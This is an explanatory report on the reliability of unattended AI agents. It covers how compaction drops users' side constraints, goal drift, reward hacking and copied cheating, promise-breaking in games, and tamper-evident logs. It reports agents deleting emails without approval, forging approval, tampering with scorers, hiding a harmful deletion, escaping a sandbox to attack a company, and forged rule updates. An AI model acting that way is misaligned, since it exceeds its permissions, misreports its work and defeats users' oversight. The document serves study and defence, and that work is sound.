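A language model remembers nothing between steps, so at every step the harness sends it the whole history, including the user's requests, the model's earlier replies and the result of every tool call. The history usually begins with a *system message*, the standing instructions from whoever set up the agent. All of this has to fit in the *context window*, the limited amount of text the model can take into account at once. An agent that reads an inbox adds every email to its history, so a big inbox fills the window quickly.

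Compaction then works roughly like this:

1. The harness notices that the history has passed a threshold, often 90–95% of the window.
2. It sends the older part to a model, usually the one doing the task, and asks for a summary.
3. It replaces the older part with the summary. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, that harness keeps the most recent messages intact.
4. The model continues from the summary and can no longer see what the summary left out.

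Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Context Compaction* that compaction shortened histories of 100,000 tokens by a factor of 182 on average. That leaves about 550 tokens, or roughly 400 words, for the goal, the progress so far, the next steps and any conditions.

The content of those 400 words depends partly on the prompt. A standard prompt from Anthropic calls for whatever would help the model continue, such as the current state and the next steps, and doesn't mention restrictions. OpenClaw's prompt has a heading for constraints and preferences, but models often leave them out.

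*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) suggests why a summary can lose a rule but keep the goal. A model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the rules, though not necessarily correctly. The agent can also reconstruct the goal from its work, such as a half-written program or a list of emails to delete, but a prohibition it has obeyed leaves no such trace. If an agent has sorted 300 emails into ones to keep and ones to delete, the obvious next step is to delete the second group. A summary can record all that work accurately without mentioning that the user hasn't agreed to the deletion.

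Wang and colleagues call such a condition a *side constraint*. It governs how the agent may do the task without changing the goal, and it applies until the user withdraws it or its scope ends. The user will probably notice if an agent loses its goal, because the agent stops working or does something odd. The loss of a side constraint is harder to notice because the agent still works toward the goal, and may do so faster.

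### Forbidden requests after compaction

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how often this leads agents to break a rule. Each test session began with a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, followed by ordinary work and then a request that the agent could fulfil only by breaking the rule. Software checked details of the agent's final tool call, such as the recipient's address, so most of the grading needed no judgement.

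None of the seven models broke a rule while the full history was in view. After that history was compacted once, they broke one 30% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 were worst at 59%, and GLM-5.1 stayed at zero. For comparison, models that had never received the rule made the forbidden call 47% of the time. The 30% figure comes from 189 of the study's 1,323 episodes, which covered seven conditions.

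Chen then had another model check whether each summary still contained the rule. The agent never broke the rule in the 90 episodes where the summary kept it, but broke it in 38% of the 315 episodes where the summary left it out. This comparison alone could mislead, because a careless model might both write bad summaries and break rules, so Chen also edited summaries directly. GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it, and never when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. This is the strongest evidence in the three studies that losing a rule causes violations.

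Compaction raised violations by an average of 50 percentage points for rules that an organisation might invent for itself, but by only 6 points for general safety norms. Among the first group, the increase was 67 points for a rule to write emails only in English and 43 for a $100 spending limit. Among the general norms, there was no increase for rules against disclosing a customer's social security number or switching off audit logs. Models learn in training to refuse such things, so they hardly need the written rule. But training can't teach a model that one particular school buys laptops from only four suppliers. The rules that a principal most needs to state are therefore most at risk, and a safety test that checks only general norms would miss the problem.

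Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it, using the five organisational rules. The table shows how often the agent broke the rule in 15 trials of each combination.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Chen has good evidence that violations depend on the summariser, since GLM looked safe only while it was reading its own summaries. But Chen goes too far in concluding that they do not depend on the agent. Given DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the rule in 14 of 15 trials and Claude in only 5. Still, if a company tests a model carefully and then has a cheaper one write the summaries, it has not tested the combination it runs.

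When Chen cut the length limit for summaries from 300 words to 15, the share that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%. The violation rate also rose with repeated compaction, reaching 78% after four rounds. Hostile text in the material an agent reads can make the loss worse.

### Repeating the inbox task

Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce Yue's accident. They filled a mailbox with 460 emails, most of them from the archive of the energy company Enron, and asked an agent running the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest deletions but wait for approval before deleting anything. The mailbox came to about 157,000 tokens, and the harness used OpenClaw's prompt to compact the history once it passed 100,000. A script then prompted the agent with phrases such as "Keep going" but never approved a deletion.

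The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any session. Afterwards, it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. The summary had lost the condition in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary kept it. The 37% is very close to Chen's figure for dropped rules, although the task and the model were different. The sample is effectively smaller than 100, because the sessions came from only 20 summaries, each continued with five different phrases. Only five of those summaries kept the condition.

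Restating the condition straight after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent asked for confirmation and called the delete tool in the same step, and it eventually deleted eight emails. In another, the agent itself wrote something resembling the user's approval. The summaries may have contributed to these failures by giving the agent a goal that contradicted the restated condition. In a session that Wang and colleagues reproduce, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional mail and spam. In some of the 13 sessions, the agent may also have disregarded an instruction it still had, which is a separate problem from losing one.

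The experiment makes Yue's explanation more credible, because the same kind of instruction disappeared in the same way with the same summary prompt, but it doesn't prove what happened on her Mac mini.

The study's broader test placed 15 different side constraints in long chats, tool-using sessions and research sessions. On average, 17% survived compaction across eight different setups. Two of these trim the history without writing a summary, and they kept almost nothing. Without them, the average is about 23%. The four setups that used open models averaged 9%. Two that used OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini averaged about 50%, but their results ranged from 7% to 98% depending on the prompt and the kind of session. The 17% average is a poor guide to any particular agent, and users can't easily tell whether their own agent will keep most of its constraints or lose them.

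Length weakens a rule even without compaction. In the tool-using sessions, gpt-oss-120b had to choose between an answer that followed the rule and one that broke it:

| What the model could see | Chose the compliant answer |
|---|---|
| Full history, no rule | 46% |
| Full history, rule at the start | 65% |
| Summary written after the rule was given | 59% |
| Summary with the rule added at the end | 98% |

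The rule had lost most of its effect before any summarisation. Chen had ruled out length as a cause, but only with a history of 5,900 tokens, which is short for an agent. Compaction could even help a little here if the summary kept the rule, because the rule would then be in a shorter text.

Users can somewhat influence which conditions survive. Conditions stated late in a session survive more often than those stated at the start. In the tool-using sessions with OpenClaw's prompt, introducing a condition with "This is an important constraint" raised survival from 24% to 38%. Repeating a condition also helped, but the benefit levelled off after about 30 repetitions.

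### Stronger models on longer tasks

Salle and colleagues tested some of the strongest models available in early 2026 on tasks lasting hours. In one task, the agent had to rebuild a command-line program from scratch, with only the manual and a copy that it could run but not read. The prompt prohibited copying the original, accessing the internet, and building on the original's code.

The first summary left out about one of the three rules on average, and by the tenth compaction about two were missing. Later summaries draw on earlier ones, so a rule that has dropped out rarely comes back. GPT-5.3-Codex lost an average of 2.7 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 lost 1.8 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.5. The two GPT models usually compacted more often than Claude and so supplied most of the later summaries, which exaggerates the rise in missing rules over time. The models lost these rules even though the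 summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist.

The agents' task scores barely fell. For the two models with the largest context windows, compacting at 160,000 tokens instead of 380,000 made no measurable difference, because they had saved their progress in files on disk and could reread it. A developer who tunes compaction by task scores would therefore not notice that an agent had lost an instruction.

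The study also examined 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents, in which users had stated 269 constraints. The summaries kept 81% of them, far more than in Wang and colleagues' tests. They omitted only 6% of descriptions of what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of limits on what the agent could touch.

Agents were not clearly more likely to break a rule after a summary had dropped it. On the rebuilding task, they broke a rule in 0.6% of the cases in which the latest summary had dropped it (23 of 3,940) and in 0.3% of those in which the summary had kept it (3 of 1,040). This difference could easily be chance, since reliably detecting a doubling from 0.3% to 0.6% would take roughly 8,000 cases of each kind. In the programmers' sessions, agents broke 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that became relevant again (29%), compared with 26 of 137 that the summary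 had kept (19%), which could also be chance. In 10 of the 12 runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule, it did so before any compaction had taken place, so compaction can't explain those violations.

These results fit with Chen's better than they seem to. Suppose that a share s of rules goes missing, that a rule becomes relevant again with probability u, and that the agent then breaks it with probability b if it is missing and a if it is still there. The share of rules broken because of the loss is:

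s × u × (b − a)

Chen's test always included a request for what the rule forbade, so u was 1. With 78% of rules missing, the result is 0.78 × 1 × (0.38 − 0), or about 30%. In the programmers' sessions, 19% of constraints went missing and half of those came up again, which gives 0.19 × 0.5 × (0.29 − 0.19), or about 1%, if the difference between 0.29 and 0.19 is real. The sessions had about six constraints each, so roughly one session in 17 would include a violation caused by compaction.

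That may be tolerable for a constraint on code style, but much less so for a ban on deleting things, where one violation can't be undone. Limits of that kind were also among the most likely to go missing. The inbox task also shows how u can be high outside a test designed to provoke violations. Deleting the emails was the natural next step, so the agent took the forbidden action without anyone asking for it.

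### Keeping rules out of the summary

Asking the summariser to be more careful only partly solves the problem. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence to Anthropic's prompt telling the model to preserve every lasting constraint, constraint survival in long chats rose from 1% to 25% with one model and from 3% to 38% with another.

Excluding the rules from summarisation works much better. Chen's version, *constraint pinning*, stores them separately, puts them back word for word after each compaction, and checks that they are still there. Violations fell to zero for all seven models. The pinned text took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. Pinning did not make the agents overcautious. They completed 99% of permitted requests with pinned rules, compared with 90% when the rule was somewhere in the full history.

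Wang and colleagues used a small language model to read each user message and add any lasting constraint to a list, which the harness attaches to the summary. The small model listed 90–95% of the constraints, and the main model then chose the compliant answer 93–96% of the time, up from about 54%. The extra reading took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens.

The extractor was weakest on constraints about what the agent may do, such as Yue's instruction. It caught 88% of them, and 83% in long chats. Its prompt also limits the list to instructions that would clearly still apply to an unrelated question several turns later, and excludes instructions about the current task. Yue's "Don't action until I tell you to" was about one inbox, so it might well be left out. The study doesn't report testing the extractor on its own inbox task, which would have shown whether it catches such an instruction.

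A stored rule can also stay on the list after it no longer applies, because the extractor, as described, adds constraints but never removes them. If Yue had approved the deletions and the harness had then compacted the history again, the instruction to wait would still have been on the list, and her approval might have been missing from the summary. Waiting unnecessarily is safer than deleting without approval, but it could stall a night's work.

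The harness therefore needs a way to change pinned rules, which creates a weakness. Chen found that a forged policy update in the agent's recent messages led models to break a pinned rule 17% of the time. A warning that only the operator could change the rules reduced the rate to 10%. A model can't reliably tell a real update from a fake one if both arrive as text. Signed messages, like those in Kodathala's gateway, would let software verify updates instead.

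A rule in the system message survives compaction if the harness preserves that message. In Chen's tests, compaction caused no extra violations of rules placed there, but it raised violations by 50 points when the same rules were in a user's message. Using the system message suits a company that sets up agents for its staff, but is less useful to someone who types a new condition into the chat partway through a session. Keeping the session's first message intact also brought violations to zero in Chen's tests, but this protects only what the user said at the start.

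VelvetShark, a guide by one of OpenClaw's maintainers, advises users to write lasting rules in files because the agent's MEMORY.md and AGENTS.md files survive compaction, unlike instructions typed in conversation. However, the harness has to reload the file each time. When Chen delivered a rule as a memory entry that became part of the history, compaction raised violations by 45 points, almost as much as for a rule in a user's message. Saving the full history to disk and telling the agent where it is isn't enough either, because an agent that has lost a rule has no particular reason to look for it.

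After the incident, Yue's agent apologised and wrote her condition into its memory as a hard rule. That should keep the text from being lost, but the agent can edit the file, and Wang and colleagues' 13 sessions show that a model can read a condition and still delete emails. VelvetShark recommends permission gates as well as saved rules. If the harness had required Yue's click before running any delete command, her emails would have been safe whatever the summary contained. Such a requirement is an externally enforced limit of the kind described in the previous section.

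Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake", made because the agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks. That inbox was small and may never have triggered compaction. If so, those weeks did not test the effects of compaction, just as months of normal operation had not exposed the bad emergency setting on Mars Global Surveyor. OpenClaw lets users start compaction themselves, so she could have tested it beforehand. If the rule had survived ten out of ten tests, she could have been 95% confident that the chance of losing it each time was below about 26%. That would be weak reassurance for an inbox, but even one failure would have clearly shown that compaction could remove the rule.

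### Rules that nobody wrote down

Pinning works only for rules that software can quote, and Chen's study excludes unstated rules. Suppose the school's office manager has twice turned down laptops because they had no warranty. An agent with the full history would probably stop proposing such laptops. After compaction, the summary might record that she rejected two offers but not why, and the harness would have no stated rule to restore.

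Before leaving for the night, the manager could ask the agent to list the conditions it believes it is working under, correct the list, and have the harness pin it. This would put some unstated rules in writing while the agent can still see the history behind them. It would also show her which rules the agent had already lost or misunderstood, if any. The list would still miss whatever neither of them had thought about, such as whether the agent may accept a different keyboard layout.

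## AI agents that still have the instruction and depart from it

Restoring a lost instruction doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it. In the inbox experiment, the agent sometimes deleted emails even after the harness repeated the user's condition. Agents may depart from an instruction they can still read because their work has slowly moved away from the goal, because they copy what other agents have done, or because departing from it benefits them.

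### Drift, mistakes and rule-breaking

In *goal drift*, an agent's behaviour gradually departs from the goal its principal set. The purchasing agent that has to find 30 laptops by 07:00 has drifted if it starts by comparing warranties, which is useful, moves on to reviews of the repair firms behind them, and is still reading those reviews at 07:00 with nothing reserved. Drift is different from losing an instruction (compaction drops the price limit from the agent's history), making a mistake (the agent reads $310 as $210), and deliberately breaking a rule (the agent knows the limit and pays more anyway).

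*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes drift as a temporary subgoal taking over from the overall goal. In one example, a search agent finds the actress it needs to answer a question, then runs three more searches on the same film. In another, a checker in a team of agents keeps sending back answers that were already good enough. Each step looks reasonable by itself, so a supervisor has to compare the whole run with the goal to notice the drift.

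Shen and colleagues trained a second model to do this while the agent works. On seven question-answering tests, it raised the agent's score by 6.66 points and stepped in less than once per task on average. Without the training, the same model added only 1.84 points, and it made a five-role team of agents perform worse. An automatic supervisor can work while the user sleeps, but adding an untrained one may make performance worse.

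### Commitment drift and binding drift

Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, divides drift into two failures that need different remedies. In *commitment drift*, the agent's intention is absent from the text it sees at later steps. For example, the purchasing agent might plan at midnight to check one supplier's stock again at 3 a.m. If that plan is missing from the text it sees later, the agent may still be looking for laptops at 3 a.m. but never make the check. In *binding drift*, the intention is still there, but the agent attaches it to the wrong object. For example, the agent might hold two reservations and intend to cancel the more expensive one, but cancel the cheaper one even though it can see both prices.

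Commitment drift overlaps with the loss of an instruction, because compaction can remove a plan as easily as a rule. However, the agent can lose its plan while the user's goal remains visible. Arjmandi's remedy is to store the plan outside the model and have ordinary code consult it at every step. The remedy for binding drift is to show each goal next to the object it concerns, in a fixed place in the text.

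Arjmandi tested both remedies on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games, by switching each one off in turn. An agent without a stored plan has nothing to drift from, so the software worked out the plan that the full system would have made, hid it from the agent, and compared the agent's actions with it. The agent never abandoned the plan when the plan store was on. When it was off, the measure could be calculated in only two of three runs, and in both the agent departed from the hidden plan at essentially every step.

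This result is weaker than it sounds because the agent in those two runs never saw the plan it supposedly abandoned. The experiment shows that code can hold an agent to a stored plan, but not how often an agent forgets its plan without such code. The system completed no levels in 52 runs, so following the plan didn't win any games either. Switching off the other remedy changed nothing because code decided which object each action affected, which made binding drift impossible. Binding drift is a plausible failure, but Arjmandi never observed it in these measurements.

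### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested drift in a simulated hedge fund from a 2025 study by Arike and others. The earlier study found drift in several models and attributed it mainly to pattern-matching, an agent's tendency to continue the behaviour in its history. In the newer study's main test, the agent is instructed in its system message to maximise profit, then receives emails urging it to care about pollution instead. No stock serves both aims, so every purchase shows which one the agent is following.

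Let S be the money in stocks that fit the goal, M the money in stocks that don't, and T the total budget. Drift is then:

0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M) / T

The drift score runs from zero, when the agent has put everything into the right stocks, to one, when it has put everything into the wrong ones. If the agent's goal is profit, a $100 million fund with $80 million in profitable stocks and $20 million in green ones has a drift of 0.2.

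GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model in the test, was the only one that clearly drifted over 30 steps of pressure. GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all showed almost no drift. Menon and colleagues then gave each of these five models the history of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and had them continue it for another ten steps. Qwen and the standard version of Gemini kept drifting, generally further from the goal. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason at length before acting usually identified the correct goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

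The system message hadn't changed, so these models still had the instruction when they departed from it. They had resisted direct appeals but gave way when shown a record of behaviour that wasn't their own. A company could easily create this situation by starting a job on a cheap model and passing it to a stronger one when the first has trouble. Testing the stronger model only on jobs it starts itself would not reveal the problem.

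Some of the inherited drift looks more like incomplete correction. In a harder version of the test, the agent had to favour low emissions at first and switch to profit at a set point. Most models that took over after the switch put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the green ones already in the fund. The system message included a sentence requiring the agent to use the whole budget, including stocks it already held. When Menon and colleagues removed that sentence from the main test, even GPT-5-mini failed to recover fully, so clearer wording helps at least some models.

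Whether a model obeys its system message when a user's message contradicts it did not reliably predict drift. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini obeyed the system message every time. Qwen obeyed it next most often but was among the models that drifted most, while Gemini usually sided with the user and still resisted the emails. Inherited drift also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent only had to sort a queue of patients, every model except Qwen recovered well from GPT-4o-mini's history in the equivalent test. Each trading test had ten runs and each hospital test five, and the models are now about a year old, so the ranking of models matters less than the finding that a bad history can undo good behaviour.

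An agent's own long history can also lead it to depart from its instructions. *Vending-Bench*, a 2025 test by Backlund and Petersson, has an agent run a simulated vending-machine business over more than 20 million tokens. The agent orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee of $2. Even the best models had runs that failed. Typically the agent misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, then went off on a tangent and rarely recovered. In one run, a Claude model decided that its business had closed and reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

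These collapses did not tend to happen when the context window filled up, so running out of room doesn't seem to explain them. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) makes the related point that the number of steps a task needs is independent of how much text a model can see at once. A larger window would therefore not necessarily have saved the vending business. Backlund and Petersson tested models from early 2025, and current models may collapse much less often.

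### Cheating to pass a check

When an agent works overnight, an automatic test is often the first check on its work. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an agent passes such a test by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the job. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. It counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up shared storage, deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

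The table shows how often nine of the 20 models cheated.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. Faisal reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant only five times, and that the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and bottom models is far too large to be chance, so a user's choice of model matters a great deal. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers but says it pays for the public ones itself.

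Even a low rate of cheating adds up over many tasks. Over 20 tasks as tempting as Gray Swan's, Astra would have about a 15% chance of cheating at least once, and Claude Fable 5.2 about a 57% chance. Most everyday tasks are probably less tempting. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 cheated about 14% of the time on cybersecurity tasks.

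*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines how agents behave after seeing another agent cheat, which Gray Swan's figures don't show. The study included 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or break its instructions by writing code that produced the faulty test's expected answer.

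Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that listed each teammate's code and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A low individual rate can therefore still lead to widespread cheating in a team. If each of 16 agents has an independent 7% chance of cheating, there is a 69% chance that at least one will, and the others may then copy it.

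Models differed widely in how much one accepted cheat influenced them. GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%, and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 44% to 96%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This ranking differs from Gray Swan's, in which OpenAI's newest models did best, although Vaid tested older OpenAI models. Vaid also cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A model that does well on one test of cheating may not do well on another.

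Luna's starting rate of 44% was so high because the team instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated. With it, 30 of 68 agents working alone did. The rule against cheating was still there, but many agents seem to have taken this description of how the check worked as permission. Similarly, a small fine made Gemini 3 Flash less compliant in the purchasing experiment described earlier.

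Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but didn't stop it. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the rejected cheats still cheated. Even a rejected cheat shows other agents a way to pass the faulty test. Operators could keep rejected work out of the shared record, but that wouldn't remove all temptation. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the test, 14% cheated, compared with none of those with an empty record.

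Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came early. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One message that named the faulty test and the rule reduced that number to 12, and a second message reduced it to 2. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Agents can also carry cheating over from one task to the next. Vaid gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, this time with nothing in the shared record. Those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate fell from 70% to 39%. Starting a new agent for each task may therefore protect against bad examples, but it also increases the risk that an instruction is lost in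 the handover.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the same networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the problem. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

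Agents have also cheated together when no one had planted a cheater among them. Faisal describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

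### Promises that cost something to keep

The agents in Vaid's experiments broke a rule that somebody else had set. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at promises instead, testing nine models in six standard games from economics. The prompt for each game included what the model had publicly announced it would do and what the other players had announced. The model then chose its real action in private, with no penalty for changing its mind.

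In one game, each of three players has five tokens and can put any number of them into a shared pool. The pool grows by half and the players split it equally. If all three keep a promise to put in everything, each ends with 7.5 tokens. If one player breaks the promise and puts in nothing, it ends with 10 tokens, 2.5 more than if it had kept the promise, and the other two end with 5 each, 2.5 fewer.

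Across all the games, the models broke 56.6% of their promises on average. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest rate, at 68.2%, and Qwen3-30B the lowest, at 29.4%. The models broke promises 73% of the time when they could gain without harming the group, and 38% of the time when their gain would harm it. The games also differ in difficulty, but the gap suggests that the models gave some weight to the other players' interests.

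The 56.6% figure is poor evidence that agents will betray the people they work for. Shi and colleagues assigned the promises to the models and told each model in its prompt that its goal was to maximise its payout, so a model that kept a promise that lowered its payout would have disobeyed its instructions. The models had to choose between the principal's stated goal and their promises to the other players, and most put the goal first. Shi and colleagues argue that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably break its own too, but they didn't test this. A school whose agent negotiates with suppliers would be wise to instruct the agent to keep its word even when a better offer arrives.

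Most of the models usually broke their promises without mentioning it in their reasoning. Shi and colleagues see this as a sign of unreflective profit-seeking more than deliberate deceit. But the prompt called for only brief reasoning, so a model might have considered the promise without writing about it. In the purchasing experiment, by contrast, the models nearly always mentioned the regulation they were breaking. A monitor that searches an agent's reasoning for mentions of breaking a commitment would work much better in the purchasing experiment than in the one with promises.

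*Empty Commitments* (2026) examines agents that promise something their setup doesn't allow, including work due after they stop running. A purchasing agent might tell the manager that it will check the price again on Saturday, although its run ends on Friday at 07:00 and nothing will restart it. The agent might be willing to check, but it won't be running, so neither a penalty nor a better memory would help. The manager needs to know before she goes home whether anything will restart the agent.

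### When the goal is wrong

Most of this research treats drifting from the goal as the failure, but Menon and colleagues point out that an agent that never drifts could be more dangerous. An agent with the aim of deceiving or manipulating people would have to pursue it steadily over a long run, and its tendency to drift currently makes that harder. A very steady agent might also resist correction.

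Their own hospital test shows the difficulty. The agent had instructions to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages and patient deaths pushed it to treat the sickest first. A critically ill patient had a 20% chance of dying at each step, or about 67% over a five-step wait. Most of the recent models kept insured patients first and scored well for it, while moving a dying uninsured patient to the front would have counted as drifting.

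Drift is still a poor safeguard against bad goals, because it doesn't reliably lead to better ones. The same weakness that might lead an agent to abandon a cruel instruction would also let it abandon a sensible one after reading a supplier's sales page. A principal needs an agent that keeps its goal under pressure from outsiders and changes it when the principal says so.

Menon and colleagues' results suggest that one model can both resist drift and adopt a new goal when its instructions change. In another trading test, they rewrote the goal in the system message after 15 steps, without announcing the change. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini, which had resisted drift best, adopted the new goal at once. Qwen and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old one. They may have overlooked the change rather than refused it, but either would make an agent equally hard to correct.

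Nobody can give a new goal to an agent they can't reach, so a steady agent with a badly chosen goal will pursue it until its deadline. This is a good reason to set short deadlines for goals the principal has never tried.

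## Auditing an AI agent's run afterwards: records that show tampering

After an unattended run, the principal has to work out what the agent did. The main evidence is usually a log that the harness writes on the computer that runs the agent, and several parties could alter it before anyone reads it. An agent that can run commands can edit files, as some agents did in July 2026, and so can an intruder who takes over the computer. The company that operates the agent may also want to hide evidence that its product broke a customer's rule.

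Cryptography can't prevent such changes, but it can make the log tamper-evident. This protects the log's *integrity*, meaning that nobody has altered its entries since the harness wrote them. A log can have integrity and still lack *completeness* if it omits something it should contain.

### Hash chains and checkpoints

A *hash function* turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and working back from a hash to the data is impractical. With a good function, such as the widely used SHA-256, nobody knows how to find two different pieces of data with the same hash.

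A *hash chain* ties each log entry to all the entries before it. If eᵢ is entry number i, its hash hᵢ is:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, i, eᵢ)

Suppose the school's purchasing agent made four payments overnight, and the second, for $9,300, broke its $9,000 limit. A toy hash function makes the chain easy to follow by hand. Starting from zero, it multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the entry's number and the payment in dollars, and keeps the last three digits. A forger then changes the recorded amount of the second payment to $8,700.

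| Entry | Payment | Hash in the log | Hash recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120 | 121 | 121 |
| 2 | $9,300, changed to $8,700 | 149 | 549 |
| 3 | $45 | 091 | 891 |
| 4 | $60 | 701 | 301 |

An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 549 for the second entry, but the log has 149. If the forger corrects that hash too, the third entry no longer fits, because the auditor now gets 891 instead of 091. The forger therefore has to replace every hash from the second entry onwards. (The toy function is far too weak for real use. Changing $9,300 to $8,300 would leave all four hashes as they were.)

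A forger who controls the whole log can replace the hashes almost instantly. The new chain ends in 301 and passes every internal check. An auditor can detect the forgery only if somebody else has a note that the log originally ended in 701. This note, called a *checkpoint*, has to be kept where the forger can't change it.

A checkpoint should also include the number of entries. If the forger deletes the last two payments, the log ends in 149 and looks like a valid log of a night with fewer payments. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, makes this point about its own log. In its current release, one administrator controls both the log and the program that checks it, so the chain can reveal accidents and tampering by people without special access, but not a rewrite by the administrator.

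The school's harness could email the latest hash and entry count to the office manager every hour as a checkpoint. An intruder who took over at 4:50 a.m. could rewrite the entries made since 4:00 without contradicting a checkpoint, but not the earlier ones. The manager would still have to compare the emails with the log. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, point out that a log is no longer tamper-evident if whoever keeps it knows nobody will check a particular checkpoint. They also warn that a dishonest operator could keep two versions of a log and show a different one to each auditor. Each version would pass its own checks, so auditors have to compare their checkpoints with each other or get them from one public source.

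### Protecting old entries from a later intruder

A system out of contact may not have the connection it needs to send checkpoints. A log with *forward integrity* protects the entries made before a break-in, even if the intruder gains full control of the computer. Bellare and Yee defined this property in a 1997 technical report and returned to the underlying methods in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2001).

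Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, describe a way to achieve this. The logging computer and a trusted computer elsewhere start with the same secret key, A₀. The logging computer uses the key to calculate a code for the first entry, which nobody could produce without the key. It then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old one, and repeats this after every entry:

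Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ)

An intruder who arrives after 500 entries finds only the key for the next one. Since nobody can reverse the hash, the intruder can't recover the earlier keys and so can't forge the earlier entries. The trusted computer still has A₀, so it can regenerate every key and check the whole log once contact resumes.

The intruder can still delete old entries, but can't replace them with convincing false ones, so the trusted computer will detect the gap. Preventing deletion requires physical means, such as a write-once disc. Schneier and Kelsey mention that the computer security writer Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

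The method is meant for machines that contact a trusted computer only occasionally, such as an electronic wallet that a bank inspects from time to time. A machine with a fast and constant connection could instead send out each log entry as it wrote it. An intruder can write anything in the log after taking over the machine, so how often the machine should make contact depends on how often its owner expects a break-in.

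If a malicious web page took control of the school's harness at 4 a.m., this method would protect what the harness had logged before then. But a dishonest operator could still forge the entire log by secretly keeping a copy of the first key.

### Finding one entry among a million

To check a single payment in a hash chain, an auditor has to go through every entry between that payment and the checkpoint. Crosby and Wallach's *history tree* avoids most of this work. It combines the hashes of neighbouring entries in pairs, then combines those results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains, which serves as the checkpoint.

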